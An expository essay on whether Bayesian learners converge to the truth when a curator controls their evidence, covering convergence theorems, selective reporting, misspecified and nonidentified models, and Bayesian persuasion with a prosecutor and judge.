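# Can a Bayesian learner become confidently wrong when others choose what it observes?

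## The Bayesian learner, its convergence theorem, and what a curator can control

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of rational belief that represents an agent's opinions as probabilities and prescribes one rule for revising them when evidence arrives. It gives much less guidance on which opinions an agent should start with, and critics complain that this makes the whole theory arbitrary. The standard Bayesian reply is that, under fairly general conditions, an agent that keeps learning is certain that its opinions will converge to the truth, whatever they were at the start. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) finds this reply in the work of the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Leonard Savage.

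That reply leaves out where the evidence comes from. In practice, someone often influences what the agent observes. For example, a company decides which trials to publish, or an experimenter decides when to stop collecting data. We call anyone in this position a curator. A curator may know what the agent believes and may want it to believe something else, and it is not obvious how much assurance a convergence theorem then gives.

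The usual setting for these theorems is very simple. An agent watches an infinite sequence of zeros and ones, its data stream, one digit at a time. Before the first digit it has a prior, P, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis about the stream. After n digits it has a posterior. The rule that leads from one to the other is conditioning: the agent's new probability for a hypothesis H is its old probability for H given the digits it has now seen,

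P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(H and x₁, …, xₙ) / P(x₁, …, xₙ).

Suppose the agent treats the digits as flips of a coin whose chance of a one, θ, is unknown, and starts with a uniform prior, which has density 1 for every θ between 0 and 1. It gives probability 1/2 to a one on the first flip, and also 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin favours ones (θ > 1/2). The first flip is a one. A coin of bias θ produces that result with probability θ, so conditioning multiplies the density at each point by θ and divides it by 1/2, the probability the agent had given to the result. The new density is 2θ. Three quarters of the area under it lies to the right of 1/2, so the agent now gives probability 3/4 to the hypothesis that the coin favours ones. Its probability for a one on the next flip has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. After k ones in n flips, that probability is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After ten ones in a row, the agent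 would give probability 2047/2048 to the hypothesis that the coin favours ones.

If the first flip had been a zero, the probability that the coin favours ones would have dropped to 1/4. The two possible posteriors, 3/4 and 1/4, average to the prior, 1/2. The same holds for every hypothesis at every stage, so an agent that conditions never expects its probability to rise or fall on average. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, and the convergence theorem is a special case of a general theorem about martingales.

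### Adding up infinitely many probabilities

Many hypotheses concern the whole infinite stream, for instance that the proportion of ones settles above one half, or that the digits eventually repeat in a cycle. To give such hypotheses probabilities, the agent needs some rule for infinite collections of events. Everyone in this debate accepts finite additivity, the requirement that for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity extends this requirement to any infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. A prior that satisfies only the first requirement is called merely finitely additive.

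The standard example of the difference is a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. All tickets must have the same probability, and it must be zero, because enough tickets with any positive probability would add up to more than 1. Under countable additivity, the probability that some ticket wins is then 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which is 0, although some ticket is sure to win. *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism* (Liu, 2020) sets out this proof that no countably additive prior can describe the lottery. A prior that is only finitely additive can describe it, by giving probability 0 to every finite set of tickets and 1 to the whole set. An agent with such a prior is certain that the winning number exceeds a million, and equally certain that it exceeds a trillion.

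Despite this oddity, neither Savage nor the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti made countable additivity a condition of rational belief. De Finetti had been a convinced advocate of finite additivity since 1930 (Regazzini 2012, *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*). *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024) reports his complaint that a purely formal axiom should not force anyone into a lopsided opinion, as countable additivity does by requiring that some finite batch of tickets in an infinite lottery get nearly all the probability. Defenders of countable additivity can reply that an agent that offers odds of zero on every ticket must lose a dollar to an opponent who bets a dollar on each. De Finetti answered that the opponent needs infinitely many bets, and that it begs the question to assume that infinitely many fair bets add up to a fair one. Savage rejected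 the requirement for a different reason. He wanted a probability for every set of possible states of the world, and he believed that a finitely additive measure could extend the ordinary notion of length to every set of real numbers but a countably additive one could not. Liu finds this inconclusive, because whether such a countably additive measure exists depends on which axioms of set theory one adopts. That criticism does not address de Finetti's complaint about the lottery. To answer de Finetti, Liu cites an argument by Howson and Peter Urbach that any actual process for picking a whole number would favour numbers early in the sequence, and asks why rational agents should have to be able to treat all the tickets as equally likely.

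### The convergence theorem

Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, credits the theorem to Paul Lévy, who proved it in 1937, and the wider result about martingales to Joseph Doob, whose book of 1953 is the usual reference. Call a hypothesis identifiable if the complete infinite stream settles whether it is true. (Strictly, it must also belong to the Borel sets, a very wide class that mathematicians build up from finite observations.) Write I_H(x) for the truth value of H on the stream x, 1 for true and 0 for false. Then for every countably additive prior P and every identifiable hypothesis H,

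P{ x : P(H | x₁, …, xₙ) → I_H(x) as n → ∞ } = 1.

By the theorem, the agent gives prior probability 1 to the set of streams on which its posterior for H goes to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false. The remaining streams are the failure set for H, which therefore has prior probability zero.

The convergence theorem is trivial for some hypotheses, such as "at least one of the first ten digits is zero." After ten digits, the posterior on every stream is 0 or 1 and correct, so the failure set is empty. Gong and colleagues point out that this holds whether the prior is countably or only finitely additive. The theorem has real content only for hypotheses that no finite number of digits can settle.

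A short argument shows why it holds there too. Under a countably additive prior, every identifiable hypothesis H can be approximated as closely as we like by hypotheses that finitely many digits decide. Let C be one of these, chosen so that the set D of streams on which C and H disagree has probability at most 0.0001. On some streams, the agent's posterior for D may at some point reach 0.01. If we group these streams by when this first happens, D has probability at least 0.01 within each group. The groups together therefore have probability at most 0.01, since otherwise the prior probability of D would exceed 0.0001. On all other streams, once the digits have decided C, the posterior for H stays within 0.01 of C's truth value, which is also H's truth value unless the stream is in D. So outside a set of probability at most 0.0101, the posterior for H comes within 0.01 of the truth and stays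 there.

Better stand-ins make the probability of the exceptional set arbitrarily small, so for any fixed tolerance, the streams on which the posterior keeps differing from the truth by more than that tolerance have probability zero. The failure set is the union of these null sets for the tolerances 1/10, 1/100, 1/1000 and so on. By countable additivity, its probability is at most 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 0, the same sum that ruled out the fair lottery.

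Without countable additivity the proof fails, though the conclusion sometimes still holds. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, constructed a merely finitely additive prior whose posteriors still converge to the truth with probability 1 for every hypothesis. For every countably additive agent, the posterior also converges at a common pace on all streams outside a set whose probability can be made arbitrarily small, but their agent lacks this stronger property. With some other finitely additive priors, even convergence with probability 1 is not guaranteed. Elga (2016), in *Bayesian humility*, counted this in their favour, because an agent without countable additivity can doubt that its opinions will converge.

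### What the guarantee leaves out

The probability of 1 in the theorem is the agent's own. Huttegger credits Clark Glymour and John Earman with the observation that the theorem therefore establishes only that the agent expects to converge, not that it will. The agent with the flat prior can expect to converge and still fail. Let H be the hypothesis that every digit in the stream is a one. The prior probability of n ones in a row is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so H has probability zero, and conditioning never raises a zero. Now suppose the stream does consist of ones for ever. After a million of them, the agent gives probability 1,000,001/1,000,002 to the next digit's being a one, but it still gives zero to H, which is true. This is consistent with the theorem, because the failure set for H contains only this stream, and the agent's prior gave the stream probability zero.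 Gong and colleagues call such a stream deceptive, because on it the posterior tends to certainty in the false answer.

The requirement that H be identifiable is easy to overlook. A coin's bias is not itself part of the data stream. The agent with the flat prior can learn about the bias only because it is certain that the proportion of ones will settle at θ. For this agent, "the coin favours ones" therefore amounts to "the proportion of ones settles above one half", and the complete stream determines whether that is true. If somebody withholds some of the zeros and the agent does not know how many, coins with different biases may yield the same proportion of ones among the reported flips. In that case, even the complete record of reported flips does not determine which coin produced it.

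The convergence theorem also doesn't guarantee any speed. If a coin lands ones 50.1 per cent of the time, it takes about a million flips before the surplus of ones is as large as two standard deviations of chance variation, and until then an agent can easily lean the wrong way. That delay can be calculated, but Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, proved that this isn't possible in general. They studied agents whose priors a computer could calculate, estimating quantities that a program can approximate from below. In some of these settings, every stream on which all such estimates converge has some quantity for which the convergence has no computable rate, meaning that no program can take a margin of error and return a number of observations after which the estimate stays within it. Their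 proof builds the halting problem, the standard example of a question no program can answer, into the quantity the agent is estimating. An agent may therefore be converging to the truth with no method for telling how close it is. For a narrower class of quantities, they found random streams on which a computable rate always exists.

### What a curator can choose

The mildest thing a curator can do is decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose a coin lands one three times in a row and then zero four times. If the curator ends the experiment after the third flip, the agent with the flat prior assigns probability 15/16 to the hypothesis that the coin favours ones. After the seventh flip, it would have assigned about 0.36. The agent conditions correctly in both cases, on true results with none omitted up to that point. The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so it does not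 apply when the curator stops at n = 3.

A curator can also choose which results to report. Every report is still true, but the agent now observes the sequence of reports, not the sequence of flips. If ten flips produce four ones, for example, the curator can report only those four. An agent that mistakes them for the whole experiment assigns probability 31/32 to the coin favouring ones, whereas all ten flips would have given about 0.27. An agent that knows some flips are missing will not make this mistake, but it needs a belief about how the curator selects results, and its conclusions about the coin will be no more reliable than that belief.

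The most powerful curator writes the sequence itself. The theorem does not protect the agent from this curator, even though the bad streams have probability zero under P, because P describes what the agent expects and does not constrain what another party shows it. Streams with probability zero can also occur. Under the flat prior, any particular run of n digits has probability at most 1/(n + 1), so every infinite stream has probability zero, including the one the agent goes on to see.

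Suppose a chance process produces the digits, and the agent's prior gives positive probability to every set of streams that has a positive chance of containing the actual one. Then the failure set, which has prior probability zero, has zero chance of containing the actual stream, so the agent's confidence is justified. A curator who has settled on one stream is a process that produces it with chance 1, so the condition requires the prior to give that particular stream positive probability. An agent can arrange this for particular streams it is worried about. If it reserves one per cent of its prior for "every digit is a one" and keeps the flat prior for the rest, 99 ones in a row raise the probability of that hypothesis to just over one half, and a million raise it to about 0.9999. It cannot do this for all streams. At most nine streams can each have a probability above 1/10, at most 99 can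 each have one above 1/100, and so on, so only countably many can have positive probability. The streams are uncountable, so nearly all of them lack this protection.

For any stream with prior probability zero, the agent also fails on the hypothesis that the stream is exactly this one. This failure matters little, since nobody would have thought of the hypothesis beforehand. It matters more whether a curator can cause failure on a hypothesis that the agent cares about and has fixed in advance. The curator cannot do so if a finite number of digits decides the hypothesis, because the failure set is then empty. For other hypotheses, the failure set can range from a single stream to a comeagre set, which is large in the topological sense although its probability is zero.

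An agent that suspects a curator can build the suspicion into its prior by giving some probability to an honest coin and some to various kinds of manipulation. This may work very well against the manipulations the agent has thought of. But the result is still a prior over streams, so if it is countably additive, the theorem applies, and for each identifiable hypothesis there is again a failure set to which the agent gives probability zero. If that set is not empty, a curator who knows the new prior well enough to find a stream in the set can show the agent that stream.

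## A coin whose tails are partly withheld

A curator can mislead an agent about a coin without inventing any results. Suppose the coin is fair, and the curator reports every head but rolls a die for each tail and reports the tail only if the die shows 1 or 2. (Heads are the ones in the data stream and tails are the zeros.) In 75 tosses, the curator reports on average 37.5 heads and 12.5 tails, so 75 per cent of the reports are heads. Because the die rolls are independent, the reports have exactly the same probabilities as fully reported tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75.

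Suppose the agent takes these reports for the complete record. It considers two hypotheses, that the coin's bias is 0.5 and that it is 0.8, and starts with even odds. Each reported head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each reported tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In logarithms, the average gain for the false hypothesis per report is

0.75 × ln 1.6 + 0.25 × ln 0.4 = 0.3525 − 0.2291 ≈ 0.123 nats,

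where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Fifty reports add about 6.17 nats, and e^6.17 is about 480, so the agent will typically give odds of roughly 480 to 1 for the falsehood. The exact figure depends on luck, since one more head in place of a tail multiplies the odds by four: 37 heads in 50 reports give about 240 to 1, and 38 give about 960 to 1. About one time in ten, the 50 reports include at least 17 tails and the agent still leans towards the truth. After 200 reports, the chance of that is well below one per cent.

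In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) points out that a fair coin could in principle land heads a third of the time for ever, and that any agent with a reasonable prior would then settle on the wrong bias. Such a sequence has probability zero if someone honestly reports every toss, but with this curator's filter the reports settle at a wrong frequency with probability one.

### Where the posterior goes when every hypothesis is wrong

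Neither of the agent's hypotheses matches the reports, which are 75 per cent heads, so statisticians would call its model misspecified. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior still concentrates on a particular set of hypotheses, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set depends on the model, the hypotheses the prior allows and the actual distribution of the observations. It contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it may contain several values if the model is misspecified, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them.

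To find this set, we need a measure of how badly a hypothesis predicts the data. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For reports that run at frequency q and a hypothesis that predicts frequency p, it is

D(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average number of nats per report by which a hypothesis with the right frequency outpredicts the hypothesis p. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. For the two hypotheses about the coin,

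D(0.75 ‖ 0.5) = 0.75 ln 1.5 + 0.25 ln 0.5 ≈ 0.1308,

D(0.75 ‖ 0.8) = 0.75 ln 0.9375 + 0.25 ln 1.25 ≈ 0.0074.

The difference between the two divergences, 0.123 nats, is the average amount by which each report favors the false hypothesis. After n reports, the log odds have moved toward that hypothesis by about 0.123n, with chance variation that grows only as the square root of n. In the long run, the agent therefore becomes nearly certain of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence, whatever odds it started with, as long as it gave neither hypothesis a probability of zero.

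Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a result of this kind for much richer models. They assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, which the prior may not allow. If the prior puts enough probability near the allowed distribution with the smallest divergence from the real one, and the model is not too complex, the posterior concentrates near that allowed distribution. These two conditions also determine how fast it concentrates.

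If the agent has two hypotheses, the curator can determine which one it comes to believe by choosing what share of the tails to report. The two divergences are equal when heads make up about 66.1 per cent of the reports, which happens if the curator reports about 51.3 per cent of the tails. If the curator reports more than that, the agent converges on the true bias of 0.5. Reporting two thirds of the tails, for example, makes heads 60 per cent of the reports, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.8 in divergence. If the curator reports less than 51.3 per cent, the agent becomes certain of 0.8. At exactly the balancing point, the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk with no drift. It rises above any level and falls below any level infinitely often, so the agent is nearly certain of each hypothesis in turn and never settles.

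*Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point even if the model is wrong, and Berk found exponential models well behaved in this respect. Coin tossing with an unknown bias is one of these models, and the two-hypothesis agent has difficulty only because its prior rules out every bias between 0.5 and 0.8. Convergence is harder to establish if the agent's behaviour affects the data. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019), Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto study agents that act on their beliefs and learn from the consequences. They note that earlier general results assumed that the agent's action settles down, which it sometimes does not.

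A wrong model is not always harmful. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that an agent estimating how one quantity depends on another can wrongly assume that the errors follow a normal distribution and still learn the dependence correctly. That assumption concerns the noise, not the dependence the agent is estimating. With the coin, the agent falsely assumes that the frequency of heads in the reports equals the bias, and it relies on that assumption to estimate the bias.

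### A better prior on the bias

Giving the agent more than two hypotheses does not solve the problem. If it starts with a flat prior over the coin's possible biases, its posterior concentrates at 0.75, where the divergence is zero. If 37 of the first 50 reports are heads, the agent gives probability 0.9997 to the hypothesis that the coin favours heads, although the coin is fair. This happens even though the flat prior has full support, meaning that it gives positive probability to every open set of biases.

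The agent with two hypotheses and the agent with the flat prior fail in different ways, though. The first is certain in advance that the frequency of heads will settle at 0.5 or 0.8. It becomes sure of 0.8, but the frequency in the stream it is watching settles at 0.75. The stream is therefore deceptive in the strict sense, and it belongs to a failure set to which the agent gave probability zero. The agent with the flat prior correctly concludes that the frequency settles at 0.75, so the conclusion of the convergence theorem holds. Its only error is in what it infers about the coin from the reports.

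The first agent could in principle detect its error from the reports. A hypothesis with bias 0.75 would beat 0.8 by 0.0074 nats per report, so after about 620 reports it would typically be ahead by a factor of 100. But an agent that only conditions can't adopt 0.75, because it gave that hypothesis a prior of zero. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) examines a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn to relax the restriction to conditioning. Their "open-minded" agents can accept new hypotheses while learning, and some versions reserve probability for a catch-all hypothesis that covers all hypotheses not yet formulated.

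Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that all the proposed versions lose the usual guarantee that the agent will converge on the true hypothesis once it has joined the list. The danger is an endless supply of false hypotheses that fit the past too well. After any 50 reports, somebody can write down a hypothesis that gave those exact reports probability 1, whereas the fair coin gave them about one in 10¹⁵. When that hypothesis fails on the next report, somebody can offer another. Sterkenburg and de Heide's own version restores a form of the guarantee by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and giving them no credit for old data, so that each counts as having predicted past reports exactly as well as the agent did.

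Bervoets, Faure and Renou go further and argue that an agent can benefit from updating in a non-Bayesian way, even if nobody else is responding to what it does. They start from Berk's set-up, in which every candidate process may be wrong. However, this agent can't learn that the coin is fair by considering more hypotheses about the reports or by changing how it updates among them, because a coin of bias 0.75 whose tosses are all reported already predicts the reports as well as any hypothesis could. The agent has to start thinking about the curator.

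### An agent that suspects a filter

If the agent knows the filter, the problem is easy. Write θ for the coin's bias and r for the proportion of tails that the curator reports. The frequency of heads among the reports is then

q = θ / (θ + r(1 − θ)).

When q is 3/4, this equation gives θ/(1 − θ) = 3r. An agent that knows r is 1/3 will correctly conclude that the coin is fair. An agent that believes it is seeing every toss takes r to be 1 and concludes that the bias is 0.75, while one that thinks the curator reports one tail in nine concludes that it is 0.25. All three become certain after seeing the same reports, and further reports will not bring them to agree.

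This doesn't contradict Savage's result that shared evidence leads agents to agree. As Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) state it in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, the result requires agents to agree on which hypotheses have probability zero and on the likelihoods, the probabilities that each hypothesis gives to the observations. The likelihoods must also differ from one hypothesis to another. The three agents here disagree about the likelihoods because each has a different view of what a given coin would lead the curator to report.

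Now suppose the agent treats r as unknown, with independent uniform priors on r and θ. It learns from the reports that q is 3/4, and so that θ/(1 − θ) is 3r, but every pair of values that satisfies this equation makes the reports equally likely. The agent's relative belief in these pairs therefore depends on the prior. In the limit, its density for r is proportional to r/(1 + 3r)², which gives a probability of about 0.70 that r exceeds 1/3 and hence that the coin favours heads. That probability was 0.5 at the start, and the agent has also learned that θ is at most 0.75. But the probability will stay near 0.70 however many more reports arrive.

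Statisticians call a model like this one nonidentified. Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, describes how such models arise in health research. Researchers could analyse ideal data with a simple, identifiable model, but the data they have fall short of that ideal. A model that realistically represents their uncertainty about the link between the two may not be identifiable. The agent that ignores the filter uses the simpler model and becomes certain of a wrong answer.

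The agent can detect some filters from the data. Suppose the curator reports only heads, and the agent assigns a prior probability of 1 per cent to this filter and 99 per cent to unfiltered reports of a coin, with a flat prior on the coin's bias. As with the earlier hypothesis "every digit is a one", 99 heads in a row then raise the filter's probability to just over 50 per cent.

The agent learns less about the coin. If the curator reports only heads, the reports show that the coin can land heads but carry no other information about its bias, so under that hypothesis the agent keeps its original probability of 1/2 that the coin favours heads. Averaged over both hypotheses, this probability climbs to about 0.96 after six heads. It then falls as the run of heads becomes too long for an ordinary coin, reaching 0.75 after 99 heads and continuing towards 1/2. The agent avoids a false conclusion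 but ends up learning almost nothing about the bias.

If the agent had also assigned a probability of 1 per cent to an honest coin with two heads, the run would have raised that probability by exactly the same factor as the probability of the filter. No further reports could distinguish the two hypotheses.

### A curator who imitates an honest coin

A curator who wants to stay hidden will not report 99 heads in a row. The curator could instead pick a number φ between 0 and 1, toss a private coin that lands heads with probability φ, and make each report match the private coin. This doesn't require lying as long as the real coin can land both ways, because the curator can keep tossing the real coin until it matches the private one and report only the matching toss.

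Suppose the agent's prior for φ is uniform, like its prior for the bias of an honest coin. If the coin is honest, a particular string with k heads in n reports has probability

∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dθ = k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!,

where θ runs from 0 to 1. If the curator is imitating a coin, the probability is the same integral with φ in place of θ. The two hypotheses therefore give every finite string the same probability, and conditioning never changes the odds between them. An agent that begins with 1 per cent for imitation has 1 per cent after a million reports. If the reports run at 75 per cent heads, it ends with probability 0.995 for the hypothesis that the coin favours heads: 0.99 from the honest hypothesis, and half of the remaining 0.01. If the coin is fair, this agent never becomes quite certain of the falsehood, but its doubt is a fixed quantity that it chose before the first report.

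The odds do move if the agent thinks an imitator would prefer some frequencies to others, but only by a limited amount. If its density for φ is 2φ, it expects an imitator to favour heads, and the odds for imitation after k heads in n reports are 2(k + 1)/(n + 2) times their starting value. With 75 per cent heads, this factor tends to 1.5, so the agent's 1 per cent probability of imitation rises to about 1.5 per cent and stays there. The whole change comes from the agent's opinion of the curator's motives. The next case considers how much an agent can learn if it knows those motives.

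Belot illustrates the same difficulty without a curator. An agent hears the outcomes of endless tosses of a coin and must say whether the coin is biased two thirds towards heads or two thirds towards tails, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The tosses will reveal the bias but not the denomination, because a nickel and a dime with the same bias give every sequence the same probability. If the agent began with probability 1/3 for each denomination, independently of the bias, it will still have 1/3 for each however many tosses it hears. Belot calls the example silly and refers readers to more serious ones, including a paper by Elliott Sober and Michael Steel on testing whether species share a common ancestor.

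Belot's main complaint is that Bayesian agents must be certain of succeeding at very hard tasks. He grants that the complaint does not apply here, because a typical agent does not expect the tosses to reveal the denomination. Likewise, an agent that takes the imitating curator seriously has a prior that correctly implies the agent will never find out whether the curator is honest.

The convergence theorem is consistent with all this, because "the curator is honest" is not an identifiable hypothesis. Gong and colleagues cite two other cases in which certainty fails for this reason, both from the paper on consensus and certainty that Schervish and Seidenfeld first published in 1990. Statisticians also use a version of Doob's theorem for hidden quantities such as a coin's bias. It assumes that the model contains the true value and guarantees convergence for a set of values with prior probability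 one. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) notes as a major drawback that the theorem does not specify which values belong to that set, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular value does.

### When an agent may ignore the selection

Not every missing result matters. If the curator had rolled the die for every toss, heads and tails alike, and withheld a third of them, the reports would still run at 50 per cent and the agent could treat them as the complete record. The statistician Donald Rubin stated the general condition in 1976. Write y for the results that the agent sees, z for the hidden ones and m for the pattern of which results are hidden. The probability of what the agent observes is then

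P(y, m | θ) = Σ P(y, z | θ) P(m | y, z),

where the sum runs over all possible values of z. Suppose that, given the results the agent sees, the pattern is equally probable whatever the hidden results are. The last factor is then the same in every term and comes outside the sum, which leaves P(m | y) P(y | θ). Only the second part depends on the bias, so the agent reaches the right posterior by conditioning on y alone. Rubin called data of this kind missing at random. The curator may look at earlier reports when deciding what to withhold, but must not let the decision depend on what the withheld tosses show. The filter in this case breaks the condition, because it hides a tail with probability 2/3 and a head with probability 0.

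A full Bayesian analysis also requires that the agent's opinions about the filter be independent of its opinions about the coin. Suppose a company publishes half of its trials if a drug works and a tenth if it does not, and picks them at random in both cases. The published trials are then a fair sample, but a small number of them is evidence that the drug fails. An agent that ignores the selection misses this evidence, though it still won't be misled in the long run if the company keeps publishing trials.

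Rubin and Daniel Heitjan later extended the condition to reports that are vague instead of missing, under the name coarsening at random. The curator must be equally likely to make a given report under every outcome compatible with it. Suppose the curator tosses a fair coin twice and announces that at least one toss was a head. If the curator makes this announcement whenever it is true, the condition holds, and the probability that both tosses were heads is 1/3. Suppose instead that the curator picks one of the two tosses at random and announces "at least one toss was a head" if it was a head, or "at least one toss was a tail" if it was a tail. Two heads then always lead to the first announcement, but a head and a tail lead to it only half the time, so the probability of two heads is 1/2. An agent that conditions only on the announcement's content gets 1/3 in both cases, which is wrong in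 the second even though the announcement was true.

The agent cannot tell from the reports whether either condition holds, because a filtered fair coin and an honest coin of bias 0.75 produce the same reports with the same probabilities. It has to know something about the curator. Without that knowledge, it can at least work out how much the missing results could matter, provided it knows how many there are. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) discusses an HIV survey of 787 people in which some test results were missing. The proportion infected is the proportion with an observed positive result plus the proportion who are infected but have no result. The data do not determine the second proportion, which could be anything from zero to the whole proportion of missing results. An agent told that a third of all tosses were hidden could likewise place the coin's bias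 between 1/2 and 5/6. The reported heads make up half of all tosses, and the hidden tosses could be all tails or all heads. To narrow the range, the agent needs an assumption about the filter. The paper considers a compromise in which the researcher puts only part of the prior on such an assumption.

A filter like this can arise unintentionally. *a consensus but its a consensus of uncertainty* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether hurricanes have become more frequent. The early records contain only storms that made landfall or that ships observed, whereas satellites now detect every storm, so the researchers had to model how the probability of detection changed over time. They could make the estimated number of hurricanes rise, stay constant or fall by changing the prior on a single parameter in ways that looked harmless. They concluded that they did not know the answer and expected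 nobody ever would.

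## A prosecutor and a seller whose interests are known

The agent watching the filtered coin went wrong because it knew too little about the curator. Economists often study agents that know what the curator wants and sometimes also know exactly how the curator produces the evidence. Such an agent can condition on how the evidence reached it as well as on what the evidence shows, and so avoid systematic error. The curator may still gain a lot by choosing what the agent sees.

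### An investigation designed to convict

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if her probability of guilt is at least 1/2. (At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts, as the prosecutor prefers.) Both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows which investigation he chose, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

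If the prosecutor chooses an investigation that reveals nothing, the judge always acquits. If he chooses one that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with an investigation that has two possible results, g and i, with these probabilities:

| | Result g | Result i |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Defendant is innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get the result g, and so do another 30 who are innocent (3/7 of the 70). Half of the 60 defendants with this result are guilty, so the judge's posterior is exactly 1/2 and she convicts them all. She acquits the other 40, whom she knows to be innocent. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

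No investigation can get him a higher conviction rate than that. An agent's posteriors must average to its prior, and here they do: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Every conviction requires a posterior of at least 0.5, so if the judge convicts a share c of defendants, her posteriors average at least 0.5c. That average must equal 0.3, so c is at most 0.6. If she required a posterior of 0.9 to convict, the limit would be 0.3/0.9, or one third, slightly more than the 0.3 the prosecutor would get by revealing the truth.

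Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that a curator who can choose any investigation can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. Suppose the curator wants the agent to reach a posterior μ with probability τ. The result that leads to μ must occur in each state ω with probability μ(ω)τ/μ₀(ω), where μ₀ is the prior. The probability of result g when the defendant is innocent is therefore 0.5 × 0.6/0.7 = 3/7, as in the table.

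The prosecutor therefore can't raise the judge's average probability of guilt. He gains because she switches from acquittal to conviction at 0.5. Lowering her probability from 0.3 to 0 in 40 cases loses him no convictions, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway, and it allows him to raise her probability to 0.5 in the other 60. If the judge instead imposed fines in proportion to the probability of guilt, and the prosecutor wanted the largest possible total, no investigation would help him.

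The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge more accurate. Without it, she acquits everyone and is right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about the 40 she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is again 70. No investigation can make her do worse than 70 on average, because she knows how informative each result is and would ignore an uninformative one. A judge who treated every g as proof of guilt could do worse. If the prosecutor chose an investigation that returns g for everybody, she would convict all 100 defendants and be right about 30.

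Knowing the investigation also limits how often the judge can be confidently wrong. Because her posteriors average 0.3, she can be at least 99 per cent sure of guilt in at most 0.3/0.99 of cases, or about 30 per cent. At most one in a hundred of those defendants can be innocent. So whatever investigation the prosecutor chooses, she is that sure of an innocent defendant's guilt in no more than about 0.3 per cent of all cases. Given enough reports, the agent that ignored the coin's filter became that sure of a falsehood almost every time.

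With the prosecutor's best investigation, the judge ends up either right or undecided. She would learn the truth if he had to keep repeating it, with independent results each time. A second g would raise her probability of guilt from 0.5 to 0.7, and a single i would clear the defendant. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a curator who has chosen the best investigation never wants to produce further information, whatever the result.

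### What the judge has to know

All of this depends on the judge knowing the prosecutor's policy. Suppose he secretly repeats the investigation up to three times and reports only the first g, if there is one. An innocent defendant now gets a g with probability 1 − (4/7)³, about 0.81. The judge, who thinks she is seeing the result of a single investigation, convicts about 87 defendants in 100. She believes each of them is guilty with probability 1/2, but only about 35 per cent are. She is right in about 43 cases out of 100, far fewer than if she had seen no evidence.

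Some rules make it harder to hide repeated tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also note that major biomedical journals consider a randomised clinical trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. Registration lets readers know about a trial even if its results never appear.

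The model also assumes that the judge and the prosecutor share a prior, and the judge's probabilities match the actual rates of guilt only if that prior does too. Suppose they both believe that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, but only 10 per cent are. The investigation then returns g for about 49 defendants in 100. Only about 21 per cent of those defendants are guilty, but the judge still gives each a 1/2 probability of guilt.

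A judge who doubted the 30 per cent figure could correct it over many cases. She knows that the investigation returns g for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones, so she can work out the proportion of guilty defendants from how often g occurs. She could not do this if she were also unsure of the policy, just as the agent could not separate a coin's unknown bias from the unknown strength of a filter.

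The model assumes that the prosecutor reports every result, but Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the possible outcomes stay the same if he may conceal a result, provided that the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify anything he does report. If the prosecutor says nothing after this investigation, the judge can infer that the result was i, because the prosecutor would have reported a g.

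### A seller who says nothing

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analysed this inference from silence in separate papers in 1981. Kamenica and Gentzkow contrast their model with these earlier ones, in which the informed party must tell the truth but need not tell the whole truth. In the standard example, a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it at no cost. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and the seller wants the highest price.

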